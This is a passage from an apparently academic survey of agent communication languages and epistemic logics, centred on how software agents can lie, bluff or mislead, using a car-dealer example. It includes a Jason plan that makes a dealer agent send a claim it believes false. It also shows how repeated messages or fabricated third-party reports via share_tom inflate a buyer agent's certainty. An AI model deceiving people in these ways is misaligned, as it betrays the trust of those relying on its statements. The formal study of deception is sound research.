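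*Exploiting Belief Bases* (2019) instead presents a semantics for epistemic logic built on belief bases, following an AI tradition that identifies an agent with the set of facts it believes. An agent explicitly believes a statement if the statement is in its base. A base can contain p without containing "I believe p", so neither introspection axiom holds automatically for explicit belief. Axiom K doesn't either, since a base can contain r and r → p without p.

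Suppose the buyer's base contains exactly those two statements, that the car passed its inspection and that if it passed it is safe. In FIPA's logic, the buyer already believes that the car is safe (p), and believes that it believes this. But it does not yet explicitly believe p, so the dealer could usefully tell it that its own beliefs imply p. The FIPA result therefore depends on reading B as "implicitly believes". A program can check whether it has stored p by looking in its base, but finding out whether p follows from everything it has stored may take a long search, which a Prolog program may never finish.

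People often fail to notice their own attitudes. Lorini (2024), in *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication*, imagines a conversational agent, Rob, which observes when Ann cycles to work and when she drives. Rob could learn that she prefers cycling when the day is dry and not too warm. Ann may never have noticed this pattern, so hearing it could help her plan her week. Under FIPA's definitions, the message would be pointless because they assume she already knows her own preferences. Lorini notes that people's imperfect rationality is hard to specify in advance, and suggests that agents learn part of their model of a person's mind.

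### Lies about beliefs

The content of a message can be a belief, so a sender can lie about beliefs without making any false statement about the car. Suppose the dealer truthfully says that the car passed its inspection and then adds, "I assume you don't take a pass to mean that a car is safe." The content is B_i ¬B_j (r → p), but the dealer believes B_j (r → p). The dealer is lying about its model of the buyer, and the lie conceals the belief that would show the true statement to be misleading.

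The dealer can't excuse this as an honest mistake, because an agent in KD45 is never wrong about its own beliefs, so any false assertion it makes about them is a lie. But if the dealer sincerely says "I think you believe the car is safe" and the buyer believes no such thing, the statement is still true, because it is about what the dealer thinks.

The dealer could instead tell the buyer that the mechanic thinks the car is safe, when the dealer believes the mechanic thinks it is unsafe. This is a lie about a third party's belief, B_k p. A buyer that believes the lie and trusts the mechanic's judgement will conclude that the car is safe. An honest mistake is possible here, because the dealer might have misunderstood the mechanic. The lie could also lead the buyer to a true conclusion, if the mechanic is wrong and the car is safe.

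Lying to the buyer about the buyer's own beliefs is much harder. If the buyer has full introspection and does not believe the car is safe, it knows that "you already believe the car is safe" is false. A buyer that has no record of whether it believes the car is safe might accept the statement, unless it checks its belief base first.

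## Sincerity conditions, and public commitments as an alternative

FIPA requires the sender of inform φ to believe φ. If the dealer tells the buyer that the car is safe but believes that it isn't, the message's precondition is false. The dealer may have informed the buyer dishonestly or, by FIPA's definition, may not have informed the buyer at all.

FIPA concedes in a footnote to its descriptions of confirm and disconfirm that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, and calls such cases "beyond the current scope of this specification". An agent that is asked whether φ is true and doesn't want to reveal what it believes can stay honest by sending a refuse message. The dealer could refuse to say whether the car is safe, though the buyer might draw its own conclusion from the refusal.

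### Two readings of the sincerity condition

An insincere inform does not count as an inform if the precondition is part of what defines the act (the constitutive reading), but it counts as a defective inform if the precondition is a rule for senders (the normative reading).

Fornara, Viganò and Colombetti, in *A Communicative Act Library in the context of Artificial Institutions*, make a similar distinction between authorisation and permission. Only the auctioneer is authorised to open an auction, so an opening message from a bidder does not open it. If the auctioneer sends the message when a rule forbids it, the auction still opens, but the auctioneer has broken the rule and may face a sanction. Sincerity works like authorisation on the constitutive reading, where an insincere speaker fails to perform the act, and like permission on the normative reading, where the speaker performs the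 act but breaks a rule.

Much of FIPA's wording favours the constitutive reading. It calls the conditions "feasibility" preconditions, and writes that an agent is able to inform another of something only if it believes it. Its Property 2 also requires an agent that intends to send a message either to believe that the message is feasible or to intend to reach that belief:

I_i Done(a) → B_i Feasible(a) ∨ I_i B_i Feasible(a)

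A dealer that thinks the car is unsafe knows that it doesn't meet the precondition for saying the car is safe. If it intends to say the car is safe anyway, Property 2 implies that it also intends to come to believe that it meets the precondition, which requires believing that the car is safe. So under Property 2, any agent that intends to lie also intends to start believing the lie.

Other passages suit the normative reading better. FIPA describes the sender's belief in φ as a sincerity condition that the act "imposes" on the sender, and an agent can fail to meet an imposed condition. Speech act theory also supports this reading. Gaudou, Herzig and Longin explain in *Grounding and the expression of belief* (2006) that the philosopher Daniel Vanderveken distinguished expressing a belief from having it. For an assertion of p to succeed, the speaker must express the belief that p. For it to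 be free of defects, the speaker must also have that belief, so a liar still makes an assertion, though a defective one.

The usual definition of a lie, asserting φ while believing ¬φ, requires the normative reading, because no such assertion is possible on the constitutive reading. On the constitutive reading, the dealer can still deceive the buyer, but its message only looks like an inform, so the buyer is wrong about the message as well as about the car. Nobody could tell from a log of messages which of them were informs.

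### Why the buyer cannot suspect a lie

Let a be the dealer's message inform(j, p), where p is "the car is safe", and suppose the dealer believes ¬p. Under property 5, the buyer believes that the message's precondition holds, so it believes that the dealer believes p (B_j B_i p). At every world, no agent believes both p and ¬p, so the buyer also believes that the dealer does not believe ¬p (B_j ¬B_i ¬p).

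The buyer believes that the dealer is not lying, so it can judge only whether the dealer is reliable. It can't even slightly suspect a lie, because the dealer is sincere in every world the buyer considers possible. If the buyer found the dealer's private notes about the faulty brakes, it would have to reject either the notes or its belief that the dealer had informed it.

Since property 5 holds at every world, the dealer believes that it applies to the buyer. So if the dealer thinks the buyer has observed the message, it also thinks the buyer considers the message sincere.

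Property 5 also applies to the sender. With the dealer as the observer, it becomes B_i(Done(a) → B_i p). A dealer that knows it has informed the buyer of p therefore believes that it believes p, which in KD45 means that it believes p. But a liar believes ¬p, so on the normative reading a FIPA agent can lie only if it doesn't notice what it has sent. The constitutive reading avoids the contradiction because the dealer knows that its message was not a real inform, and the buyer may suspect this. But then the dealer has not asserted anything, so it has not lied. A logic meant to describe liars has to drop property 5 or let receivers withdraw the assumption.

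### A sincere statement with an insincere performative

FIPA uses the word "sincere" only for the sender's belief about the content. Suppose a dealer believes r, that the car passed its inspection, and sends confirm r to a buyer that it knows has never thought about the matter. The dealer is sincere in FIPA's sense. The buyer will conclude from the performative that the dealer thinks the buyer already leans towards r (B_i U_j r), but the dealer doesn't believe this. A salesperson who says "as you've probably heard" to someone who has heard nothing creates a similar impression.

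The dealer might also send inform when it should not. Suppose the mechanic has told the dealer, in confidence, that the buyer thinks the car failed its inspection. The dealer should send disconfirm ¬r, but that would reveal that it knows the buyer's opinion. If it sends inform r instead, the buyer concludes that the dealer didn't know the buyer already had an opinion.

An agent in KD45 is never wrong about its own beliefs, so it can't break the conditions about the receiver through an honest mistake. A violation may still come from carelessness rather than deception, for example if a programmer used confirm for all statements.

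The dealer would have lied if it had sent inform(j, B_i U_j r), meaning "I think you lean towards believing that the car passed", because it would have asserted something it knew to be false. When it sends confirm r, it asserts only r and conveys the same falsehood through the choice of performative. A definition of lying that requires the content to express a false belief does not cover this, and "misleading" is the better word for it.

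### What an outsider can check

Applying these distinctions requires knowing what the dealer believes, but the buyer or the operator of a marketplace sees only messages. If a definition refers to what a program believes, and there is no general way to say what an arbitrary program believes, nobody can determine whether the program complies. Vieira and colleagues trace this objection to two 1998 papers, one by Michael Wooldridge and one by Munindar Singh. Vieira and colleagues give the example of old software inside an agent that exchanges KQML or FIPA messages on its behalf. No one has defined when the old software believes anything, so no one can prove that its messages are sincere.

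The objection is both practical and computational. Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* considers autonomous agents with different designs. There is no uniform way to determine such agents' beliefs and intentions, so a test that works for the buyer's program may not work for the dealer's. According to a summary of Wooldridge's *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, he called a semantics verifiable if an inspector can decide from a program's source code alone whether the conditions for a message hold. KQML and FIPA's 1997 language fail this test in practice, because deciding whether a program believes what it sends would mean checking undecidable properties, which no algorithm can settle in every case. Wooldridge also gave two example frameworks that pass because they define meaning by the program's states. Pitt and Mamdani turned to protocols for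 a similar reason.

Lies show the problem clearly, because a lie and an honest assertion can be identical as messages. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, describes how Sklar and colleagues added lying to a language in which agents exchange arguments. They could not usefully add a performative called "lie", since performatives are public and an agent that announces it is lying can't really lie. They kept the performative assert and gave it a second set of preconditions:

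| | Honest assertion of p | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender can argue for from its own knowledge and the receiver's public statements | p | ¬p |
| What it must add to argue for p | Nothing | Invented statements, J_i |
| Change to the sender's public statements | p joins them | p joins them |

An outsider can observe only the last row. The liar must also remember what it has made up for each partner to avoid contradicting itself.

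Vieira and colleagues answer the verification objection by defining communication only for agents written in AgentSpeak, a logic-based language in which each agent has a belief base and a library of plans. The belief base is a set of simple facts, such as passed_inspection(car). Earlier work had defined precisely what it means for an AgentSpeak agent to believe, desire or intend something. An inspector with access to the dealer's belief base could check whether it contained a message's content when the dealer sent the message.

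The inspector could find insincere messages, because an AgentSpeak agent sends a message when a plan it is executing includes that step, and a programmer usually writes those plans. Someone who wanted a lying dealer could write a plan that sends safe(car) regardless of what the belief base contains. If safe(car) is missing from the base, the dealer was insincere, but it may have been either lying or bluffing. The inspector could identify a lie only if the programmer had chosen to include another entry, such as unsafe(car).

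This reply works where one organisation controls all the agents or can demand to inspect them. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that their semantics formally covers only AgentSpeak agents. They think others could use the same ideas for different languages, but that wouldn't let the buyer read a stranger's belief base.

### Assertions as commitments

Singh's alternative defines a message by its effect on social commitments, which are public obligations. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) gives the example of a seller whose offer creates a commitment. If the buyer accepts, the buyer becomes committed to paying the price and the seller to supplying the goods, and nobody has to know what either of them believes.

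Fornara and colleagues apply this approach to assertions. They write a commitment as Comm(state, debtor, creditor, content). If the dealer informs the buyer that the car is safe, the dealer is the debtor, the buyer is the creditor and the content is p. The commitment then goes through these stages:

1. The message creates the commitment in the state "unset", provided that no commitment with the same debtor, creditor and content already exists.
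2. The same message changes the state to "pending", which puts the commitment into force.
3. The commitment stays pending while the truth value of p is undefined. It becomes "fulfilled" if p turns out to be true and "violated" if p turns out to be false.

A commitment can also end as "cancelled", but the debtor may cancel it only while it is unset. A request leaves the receiver with an unset commitment, which it can accept or refuse. An inform creates a commitment that takes effect at once, so the dealer can't withdraw its statement, though the buyer can release the dealer from it.

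None of these conditions refers to belief, so the model does not distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. If the car is unsafe, the dealer's commitment is violated, whether the dealer lied, bluffed or trusted a bad report. If the dealer believes the car is unsafe but says it is safe, and it is in fact safe, the commitment is fulfilled and the lie goes unrecorded. Lies about the dealer's own beliefs are even harder for this approach to handle. If the content is "I believe the car is safe", no outsider can establish whether it is true, and the commitment would presumably stay pending forever.

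An agent can't send an insincere confirm in Fornara and colleagues' model. They say that the model can't define confirm or disconfirm, because those types depend on what the sender knows about the receiver's uncertainty. Without them, no message type carries information about what the sender believes about the receiver.

A true but misleading message creates only a fulfilled commitment. If the dealer tells the buyer that the car passed its inspection, and it did, the dealer has violated nothing. The buyer can even be the one who violates a commitment. Suppose the buyer had earlier told the dealer its rule of thumb, that if the car passed, it is safe (r → p). That statement was also an inform, with the buyer as debtor, so the buyer's commitment is violated once the car proves unsafe.

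The institution in which the agents trade could change this result. Fornara and colleagues define norms as rules that create, update or cancel commitments in response to events. In their auction example, a norm commits the auctioneer to opening the auction within a set time once the start time arrives and at least two participants have joined. A used-car market could have a norm that commits any seller that reports a passed inspection to the car being safe. The misleading dealer would then have violated a commitment. But someone would have to foresee the false conclusion and write a norm for it, and a dealer that had never heard of the buyer's rule of thumb would violate the commitment too.

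Chopra and colleagues take the public approach further with protocols that specify what information each message needs and supplies. An agent may send a message if the messages it has already sent and received contain the values the new message needs, but not the values the new message sets. In one deliberately faulty purchase protocol, the buyer and the seller can both set the value "paid", and their checking tool reports the conflict before anyone has built the agents. The tool checks whether agents can give conflicting values for the same item, so it does not catch a single false value. Chopra and colleagues call the FIPA approach "long outdated", though one of them, Singh, was among its earliest critics and is not a neutral judge.

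### Publicly grounded beliefs

Gaudou and colleagues keep the logic of belief but apply it to what agents have expressed in public. They write G_K φ when φ is publicly grounded for a group K, which means roughly that the group's members have publicly expressed φ and accepted it as true. Some members may privately disagree, as long as they don't show it. For a group with one member, grounding is the same as belief, so B_i can keep its usual meaning.

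The operator G_K obeys the KD45 axioms. Every member of the group is aware of the record, so G_K φ implies B_i G_K φ for each member i. But G_K φ does not imply B_i φ, and the record can contain something that no member believes.

Before i can inform j of φ in front of the group K, the record must contain none of the following: that i believes φ, that i does not believe φ, that j believes φ, or that j does not believe φ. (If j has already said that it doesn't believe φ, i would be trying to convince it rather than inform it.) Anyone who has followed the conversation can check these conditions. The message then adds three things to the record:

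| Added to the record | Meaning | What would make it insincere |
|---|---|---|
| G_K B_i φ | i believes φ | i does not believe φ |
| G_K I_i B_j φ | i intends j to believe φ | i has no such intention |
| G_K B_i ¬B_j φ | i believes that j does not believe φ | i does not believe this about j |

The dealer can now lie without any contradiction. It believes ¬p and has publicly expressed the belief that p, so B_i ¬p and G_K B_i p are both true. Unlike a FIPA agent under property 5, the buyer can privately think that the dealer is lying. According to Gaudou and colleagues, however, the buyer can't deny that the dealer has incurred a commitment. They define the commitment created by asserting φ as G_K B_i φ. This commitment concerns the dealer's belief, whereas the one in Fornara and colleagues' model concerns the car. The record of the dealer's belief is therefore still correct if the dealer makes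 an honest mistake about the car, but false if it lies, although the other agents may have no way of finding out.

Gaudou and colleagues give an example with three agents, 0, 1 and 2. Agent 0 privately believes that agent 2 is smart, but tells agent 1 that it isn't, and agent 1 agrees. When agent 2 joins the conversation, agent 0 says that agent 2 is smart, and the other two accept this. It is now on record between agents 0 and 1 that agent 2 isn't smart, and on record among all three that it is. Agent 1 took part in both conversations, so it can see that agent 0 has expressed incompatible beliefs, though agent 0 might have changed its mind in between.

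A liar must stay consistent within one group, because it may not inform the group of φ after publicly expressing that it doesn't believe φ. It also can't admit a lie while telling it. Saying "The car is safe, but I don't believe it" would publicly express both a belief that the car is safe and a belief that the speaker lacks that belief, which KD45 does not allow.

In the third row of the table, the sender publicly expresses its view of the receiver. If the dealer informs the buyer of r while thinking that the buyer already believes r, it publicly expresses a view of the buyer that it doesn't hold. This standard is stricter than FIPA's, because a dealer that has never considered the buyer's opinion would also express a belief about the buyer that it doesn't have.

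It also means that the dealer still can't tell the buyer "you believe p". The message would record that the dealer believes B_j p and, by the third row, that it believes ¬B_j B_j p. In KD45, ¬B_j B_j p is equivalent to ¬B_j p, so the record would be contradictory. Yet Gaudou and colleagues discuss a case where one agent asserts that another believes something, and they restrict one of their axioms so that the second agent can publicly disagree. Their definition of inform apparently needs a similar exception.

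When the dealer tells the misleading truth about the inspection, the record depends on what the buyer has said. If the buyer never mentioned its rule of thumb, the record contains nothing about safety, and all three things that the dealer expressed may be sincere. If the buyer stated the rule, the record contains G_K B_j (r → p). Once the buyer publicly accepts r, it follows that G_K B_j p, so the buyer's false conclusion is on the record too. The dealer is aware that the buyer stated the rule, so it can't claim otherwise. But the record still lacks the dealer's belief that the car is unsafe, so an observer can't rule out that the dealer also drew the false conclusion.

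Gaudou, Herzig and Longin, with Matthias Nickles, also proposed a semantics for FIPA's language on this basis in *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* (2006). They describe it as fully verifiable. An observer can verify whether a message is consistent with the public record, but not whether the sender believes it.

### The case for keeping private beliefs

Defenders of mentalistic semantics can reply that both public approaches record what an agent said but not whether it meant it. That may be enough to settle disputes, since a marketplace can make the dealer compensate the buyer for an unsafe car without asking what the dealer believed. But a lie by definition depends on what the speaker believed, so a public record alone can't identify one. Heidenreich points out that even Sklar and colleagues' definition, which refers to the sender's private knowledge, omits any intention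 to deceive, and he suspects that definitions based on speech acts may generally have this problem.

Gaudou and colleagues add that a public layer of commitments can't always replace private mental states, especially in a theory of how agents deliberate. The buyer, for example, has to decide whether to deal with the same seller again. If the dealer made an honest mistake about the car, the buyer might ask it to use a better mechanic. If the dealer lied, a better mechanic wouldn't help, because the dealer already knew the car was unsafe.

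## How agents update their model of each other when a message is sent

A buyer that wants to tell a dishonest seller from a badly informed one needs a record of what the seller believes. FIPA's property 5 lets the buyer infer something about those beliefs from a message, but FIPA gives no procedure for storing or revising the conclusion. Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues designed one in *On the Formal Semantics of Theory of Mind in Agent Communication* (2018). Most earlier work on agents that reason about each other's minds had assumed that each agent already had a model of the others. Panisson and colleagues wanted agents to build these models from the messages they exchange. They extended AgentSpeak, the language for which Vieira and colleagues had defined messages, and implemented the result in Jason, a platform that runs an enlarged version of the language.

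### How an AgentSpeak agent runs

In Jason's notation, a plan that makes the dealer lie could look like this:

```
+interested(buyer) : ~safe(car)
    <- .send(buyer, tell, safe(car)).
```

The part before the colon is the event that triggers the plan, here the dealer's new belief that the buyer is interested. The part between the colon and the arrow is the context, which must hold for the plan to apply. The part after the arrow is what the agent does. The tilde is Jason's strong negation, so the plan applies only if the dealer believes that the car is not safe. With "not safe(car)" as the context, the plan would also apply if the dealer had no belief about whether the car is safe.

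An operational semantics defines a language like this through rules for how an agent's state changes from one step to the next. Vieira and colleagues call the state a configuration. It has five parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| ag | The agent's beliefs and plans and, in the extended version, its models of other agents |
| C | Its intentions (stacks of partly executed plans), the events it has yet to handle, and the actions it is about to perform |
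| M | Its inbox and outbox |
| T | Temporary notes, such as which intention it is executing |
| s | The current step of its reasoning cycle |

Each rule lists conditions and the changes that the interpreter, the program that runs the agent, makes to the configuration when those conditions hold. The interpreter starts a cycle by taking a message from the inbox, if there is one. It then picks an event, finds a plan for it whose context holds, adds the plan to the agent's intentions and executes one step of an intention.

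When the dealer notices the buyer's interest, the interpreter finds the plan above, checks that the belief base contains ~safe(car) and makes the plan an intention. When it reaches the send action, it puts the message in the dealer's outbox. The network moves the message to the buyer's inbox, and the buyer handles it at the start of a later cycle.

### Sending a tell without believing it

Vieira and colleagues' rule for sending a tell has only two conditions. The next step of the current intention must be a send action, and the performative must not be one of the three question types, which have their own rule because the sender waits for a reply. The interpreter never checks whether the content is in the sender's belief base. Jason's documentation describes tell as a message whose content the sender expects the receiver to add to its beliefs, and it doesn't require sincerity. Panisson and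 colleagues add a prediction about the receiver, but they don't require the sender to believe the content either. The dealer can therefore send p ("the car is safe") while believing ¬p, which FIPA's precondition for inform rules out.

In the rules of Vieira and colleagues, the interpreter itself composes the reply to an ask-if. It sends tell if the content follows from the agent's beliefs and untell if it does not. A programmer can decide which questions the agent accepts, but any question it accepts gets an honest answer.

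Jason's automatic reply to a question could undo the dealer's lie. If the buyer has accepted p and then asks the dealer whether p is true, the dealer's interpreter replies with untell, because the dealer's belief base doesn't contain p. If the buyer accepts the reply, its own interpreter removes the dealer as a source for p, and deletes p altogether if the buyer had no other source. To prevent this, the programmer would have to make the dealer ignore the question or replace the automatic reply, and Jason allows programmers to redefine performatives. In the examples of Panisson and colleagues, agents answer questions by following plans, and a programmer can write a plan that makes the agent lie.

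### What each side records

In the original language, a buyer that accepts the dealer's message adds safe(car)[dealer] to its belief base, with the source in brackets. According to Vieira and colleagues, such an annotation means that the named agent wanted the receiver to believe the statement, which is true whether the sender is lying or honest. The buyer can use the annotation in its plans, for example by acting on safe(car) only if both the dealer and a mechanic are sources for it. Vieira and colleagues mention that nested annotations could represent beliefs about other agents' beliefs, but leave them out.

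Panisson and colleagues give each agent a separate store for its model of the others, and both sender and receiver update their stores with each message. With Des_i φ for "agent i desires φ", these are the updates when i sends a message to j:

| Message | i adds to its model of j | j adds to its model of i | Other effects on j |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell φ | B_j φ | B_i φ | It adds φ to its beliefs, with i as the source |
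| achieve φ | Des_j φ | Des_i φ | It gets a new event, which one of its plans may handle by pursuing φ |
| ask-if φ | j believes that i desires to know φ | i desires to know φ | It may have a plan for answering |

An agent believes every entry in its own store. If B_i φ is in j's store, then j believes that i believes φ, written B_j B_i φ in the earlier sections.

When i sends a tell, the function func_send predicts whether j will believe φ, using i's existing model of j and any relevant beliefs i holds. When j receives the message, func_rec estimates in the same way whether i believes φ. Each new entry has a label γ, which can express how certain the agent is of it. Panisson and colleagues leave both functions to the programmer because a good prediction depends on the application. Such a prediction could take account of trust, reliability and the agents' self-interest.

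Suppose the dealer sends its lie to a buyer that has no opinion about the car, and both functions predict belief:

| | Dealer's beliefs | Dealer's model of the buyer | Buyer's beliefs | Buyer's model of the dealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | ¬p | nothing about p | nothing about p | nothing about p |
| After sending | ¬p | B_j p | nothing about p | nothing about p |
| After receipt | ¬p | B_j p | p, source: dealer | B_i p |

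The dealer updates its model of the buyer as soon as it sends the message, so its entry about what the buyer believes is false until the message arrives, and stays false if the message is lost. After the message arrives, the dealer's model of the buyer is correct, but the buyer has false beliefs about both the car and the dealer. An honest dealer would have left exactly the same entries in the buyer's stores.

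Unlike FIPA's property 5, these rules allow a receiver to be suspicious. A programmer could write a func_rec that gives low certainty to anything a seller claims about its own goods. But the certainty label γ applies only to the buyer's model of the dealer. The statement p enters the buyer's belief base with its source but no γ, so a suspicious buyer also needs plans that treat the dealer's claims with caution. Under the rules of Vieira and colleagues, the buyer could instead refuse the message using SocAcc ("social acceptance"), a test the programmer defines. The interpreter would then discard the message, leaving the buyer with no record of the dealer's claim.

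The tell rule adds B_j p to the dealer's model of the buyer, but it doesn't add B_j B_i p, the belief that the buyer thinks the dealer is sincere. A lying dealer that wanted to know whether the buyer suspected it would need a plan for working that out. Panisson and colleagues also give no rule for updating these models after an untell. If the dealer later withdraws its claim, the buyer may stop believing p but still have B_i p in its model of the dealer.

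The tell rule is just as limited when the dealer truthfully says r, that the car passed its inspection. The dealer adds B_j r to its beliefs, and the buyer adds r and B_i r. Even if the dealer knows the buyer's rule of thumb that a car that passed is safe, the tell rule does not add B_j p. But every update also creates an event, so a programmer could write a plan that responds to the addition of B_j r by adding B_j p. The same group has written a car-dealer program that uses its model of the buyer to mislead.

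### Requests and questions

Panisson and colleagues illustrate achieve with a professor agent, John, who asks a student agent, Bob, to read a paper. John records that Bob desires to read it, and Bob records that John desires him to read it. Bob's plan for such requests applies only if he believes that his supervisor desires him to read the paper, so the new entry in his model of John allows him to act. Panisson and colleagues consider it safe for Bob to infer John's desire from the message. But the rule for sending achieve does not check the sender's desires, so an agent can request something it doesn't want.

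After an ask-if, the sender records what the receiver now believes about the sender's desires, so the entry has one more level of nesting than after a tell. If the buyer asks whether the car is safe, it expects the dealer to believe that the buyer wants to know.

In a follow-up on uncertainty, the group shortened "i desires to know φ" to Des_i φ, the same formula as for achieve. In their example, a student, Alice, asks John whether a seminar on two particular subjects is scheduled, and John concludes that she probably wants to give it. That guess is plausible for a seminar, but under the same rule, if a buyer asks whether the brakes are faulty, the dealer would record that the buyer desires faulty brakes.

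### When agents share a belief

Vieira and colleagues proposed that an agent shares a belief with another when its belief base lists both agents as sources of that belief. In the procedure for this, as Panisson and colleagues describe it, agent i tells j that φ and sends an achieve message asking j to make φ a shared belief. Agent j then tells i that φ. Panisson and colleagues later defined sharing differently. In their definition, i shares φ with j when i's stores contain both φ and B_j φ (j believes φ), and i is certain enough of B_j φ for the purpose.

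They then state a proposition that agents with theory of mind can reach a shared belief with fewer messages. If i believes φ and tells j, the tell rule immediately adds B_j φ to i's model, so i meets the new definition after one message. Once j accepts the message, j believes φ and B_i φ, so j meets the definition too. Agents without theory of mind need at least two tells, one in each direction. With theory of mind, one is enough because i's prediction that j will believe φ replaces a reply from j.

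For this to work, Panisson and colleagues assume that the agents cooperate and trust each other and that the network delivers every message. They can then ignore γ. The following table shows what happens to a buyer with no earlier opinion about p if one of these assumptions fails and the dealer still predicts that the buyer will believe it:

| Case | Dealer meets the definition | Buyer meets the definition | Both believe p |
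|---|---|---|---|
| The dealer believes p and the buyer accepts it | yes | yes | yes |
| The dealer believes ¬p and the buyer accepts p | no | yes | no |
| The dealer believes p, but the message is lost or the buyer discards it | yes | no | no |

In the second case, the buyer's stores contain p and B_i p, so by the definition it shares the belief p with the dealer, even though the dealer believes ¬p. The dealer can tell that they disagree, because its own stores contain ¬p and B_j p. This isn't a counterexample to the proposition, because a lying dealer isn't cooperating. But the definition only describes what one agent takes to be shared, so an agent can meet it even when no other agent holds the belief.

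The older definition has the same weakness. If the buyer also records p as its own belief, its belief base lists both the buyer and the dealer as sources, although the dealer's name shows only that the dealer claimed p.

In an example from Panisson and colleagues, two students, Alice and Bob, prepare a seminar together. Alice knows about theory of mind and Bob knows about multi-agent systems, so they teach each other until both can answer the audience's questions. If Alice gave Bob a false definition, he would repeat it to the audience and expect her to agree. In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues turned to agents that use their models of others to deceive. The assumptions of cooperation and trust do not hold for these agents.

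### Measuring certainty

In the follow-up, the group replaced γ with numbers. A sender labels its new entry with α, its certainty that the message will arrive, and a receiver uses β, the degree to which it trusts the sender to tell the truth. Each label also includes the time. An agent keeps all its entries for the same belief and combines them with this formula:

P(B_j φ) = min(1, average of the recorded values + λn)

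Here n is the number of entries, and λ is a bonus for each one. An agent shares φ with j if it believes φ and P(B_j φ) is at least χ, a threshold that the programmer sets.

In the group's example, α = 0.9, β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and χ = 1. The receiver's certainty rises to 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 after one message and to 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 after a second, so the receiver then counts the belief as shared. The group presents the second message as a way for the sender to become more certain, but by their formula the sender's certainty is already 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 after the first.

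As long as λ is positive, agents that keep repeating the same information eventually reach any threshold up to 1. The group drew this from the literature on common knowledge, in which repeated communication makes each side more confident about what the other believes. This makes sense when the sender's network is unreliable, because each repetition is another chance for the message to arrive.

A liar can exploit the same bonus by repeating a message. With λ = 0.1, a buyer that trusts the dealer at only 0.3 becomes certain that the dealer believes p after seven identical messages (0.3 + 7 × 0.1 = 1), even though the seventh is no better evidence of the dealer's sincerity than the first. A buyer with no trust at all becomes certain after ten.

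A sender can instead ask the receiver what it believes and wait for an answer. In the example, the sender then has one entry at 0.9 for its original message and one at 0.8 for the reply, which average 0.85. If it had repeated its message, the average would have been 0.9. The formula therefore gives less weight to the receiver's answer than to a repeat of the sender's message, though in both cases the bonus brings the total to 1.

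For simplicity, the group also sets β equal to the receiver's trust in the source. But a buyer may distrust a dealer for lying or for making frequent mistakes, and only lying is a reason to doubt that the dealer believes what it says. If the dealer is careless but honest, the buyer should give B_i p a high value, even if the buyer has little confidence in p.

These numbers can affect decisions. John estimates how likely a student is to accept a task by multiplying his certainty that the student likes that kind of work by his certainty that the student knows each subject it requires. For a paper on two subjects, Ted scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 and Alice scores 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504, so John offers it to Ted. John's figures come from what the students have told him, and the scores are so close that a student could change the result by exaggerating.

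### Passing on a model of someone else

An agent may also learn about another's beliefs from a third party. In *Distributed Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), da Silva, Rocha and colleagues added a performative called share_tom, which an agent uses to send an entry from its model of someone else. They tried it in a system for detecting stress at work, where each person talks to a personal agent through a chatbot and can report that a colleague seems stressed. The agents exchange these reports, so each can compare what its user says with what colleagues have noticed. In one of their examples, γ is the chatbot software's confidence that it has understood the user, and doesn't measure whether the user is honest.

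If every agent broadcast every change in its models, the others would constantly have to process updates. da Silva and colleagues therefore propose that each agent keep only the information relevant to itself and send another agent only what is relevant to that agent. Under this proposal, the sender decides what the receiver needs to know.

Suppose the dealer uses share_tom to send the buyer B_k p, which means that the mechanic k believes the car is safe, with certainty 0.9. The buyer adds B_k p to its own model of the mechanic with the same certainty. If the dealer had sent B_k p in an ordinary tell, the buyer would also have recorded that the dealer believed B_k p. The rule for share_tom adds no such entry, and it does not reduce the certainty if the buyer distrusts the dealer, so a lie about the mechanic's beliefs enters the buyer's model with whatever certainty the dealer chose.

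Agents may then have several entries for the same belief from different times. Da Silva and colleagues describe two simple policies, which are to use the most recent entry or the one with the highest certainty. Under the second policy, an agent keeps using a false report with certainty 0.9 even after it receives a correction with certainty 0.8.

To combine the views of different agents about a statement φ, they use this formula:

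γ = δ + (1 − δ) · κ · (s − o) / (s + o)

Here s is the number of agents that believe φ, o is the number that believe ¬φ, and δ is the sum of the supporters' certainty values divided by s + o. The constant κ controls how strongly the balance of opinion affects the result.

Suppose κ = 0.5 and every supporter of p has a certainty of 0.8. If the dealer is the only agent with a view, the result is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Ten supporters would also give 0.9, because the fraction is always 1 without opposition. If the dealer supports p and the mechanic believes ¬p, δ falls to 0.4 and the fraction to 0, so the result is 0.4. If two more agents then support p, δ is 0.6, the fraction is 0.5 and the result rises to 0.7.

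The dealer can get those two supporters without accomplices by using share_tom to tell the buyer that its assistant and the car's previous owner both believe the car is safe. The buyer adds both entries to its models and counts three agents in favour, although neither the assistant nor the previous owner has said anything.

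## What a lie does to both agents' beliefs

Panisson and colleagues left it to programmers to decide how an agent predicts what a receiver will believe. Dynamic epistemic logics provide a way to calculate this. They treat a message as an operation on a possible-worlds model that changes which worlds the agents consider possible. The agents' new beliefs, including their beliefs about each other, follow from the changed model. Hans van Ditmarsch's *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* works out such operations for one agent lying to another.

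### Truthful, lying and bluffing announcements

An agent with consistent beliefs can have three attitudes to a statement φ, and each gives a different kind of announcement:

| Announcement of φ by i | Precondition |
|---|---|
| Truthful | B_i φ |
| Lying | B_i ¬φ |
| Bluffing | ¬(B_i φ ∨ B_i ¬φ) |

"Truthful" here means honest, so a dealer that wrongly believes the car is safe and says so is truthful but mistaken. In ordinary usage, bluffing means feigning a belief. That definition would require only ¬B_i φ, so every lie would also be a bluff. Van Ditmarsch keeps the two apart because people usually think it worse to say something you believe is false than something you merely don't believe.

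None of the preconditions mentions the receiver. Van Ditmarsch considered requiring that the receiver think the lie might be true (¬B_j ¬φ), or that the sender believe this (B_i ¬B_j ¬φ). He decided against both because we would still call a statement a lie even if the speaker didn't know whether it was believable.

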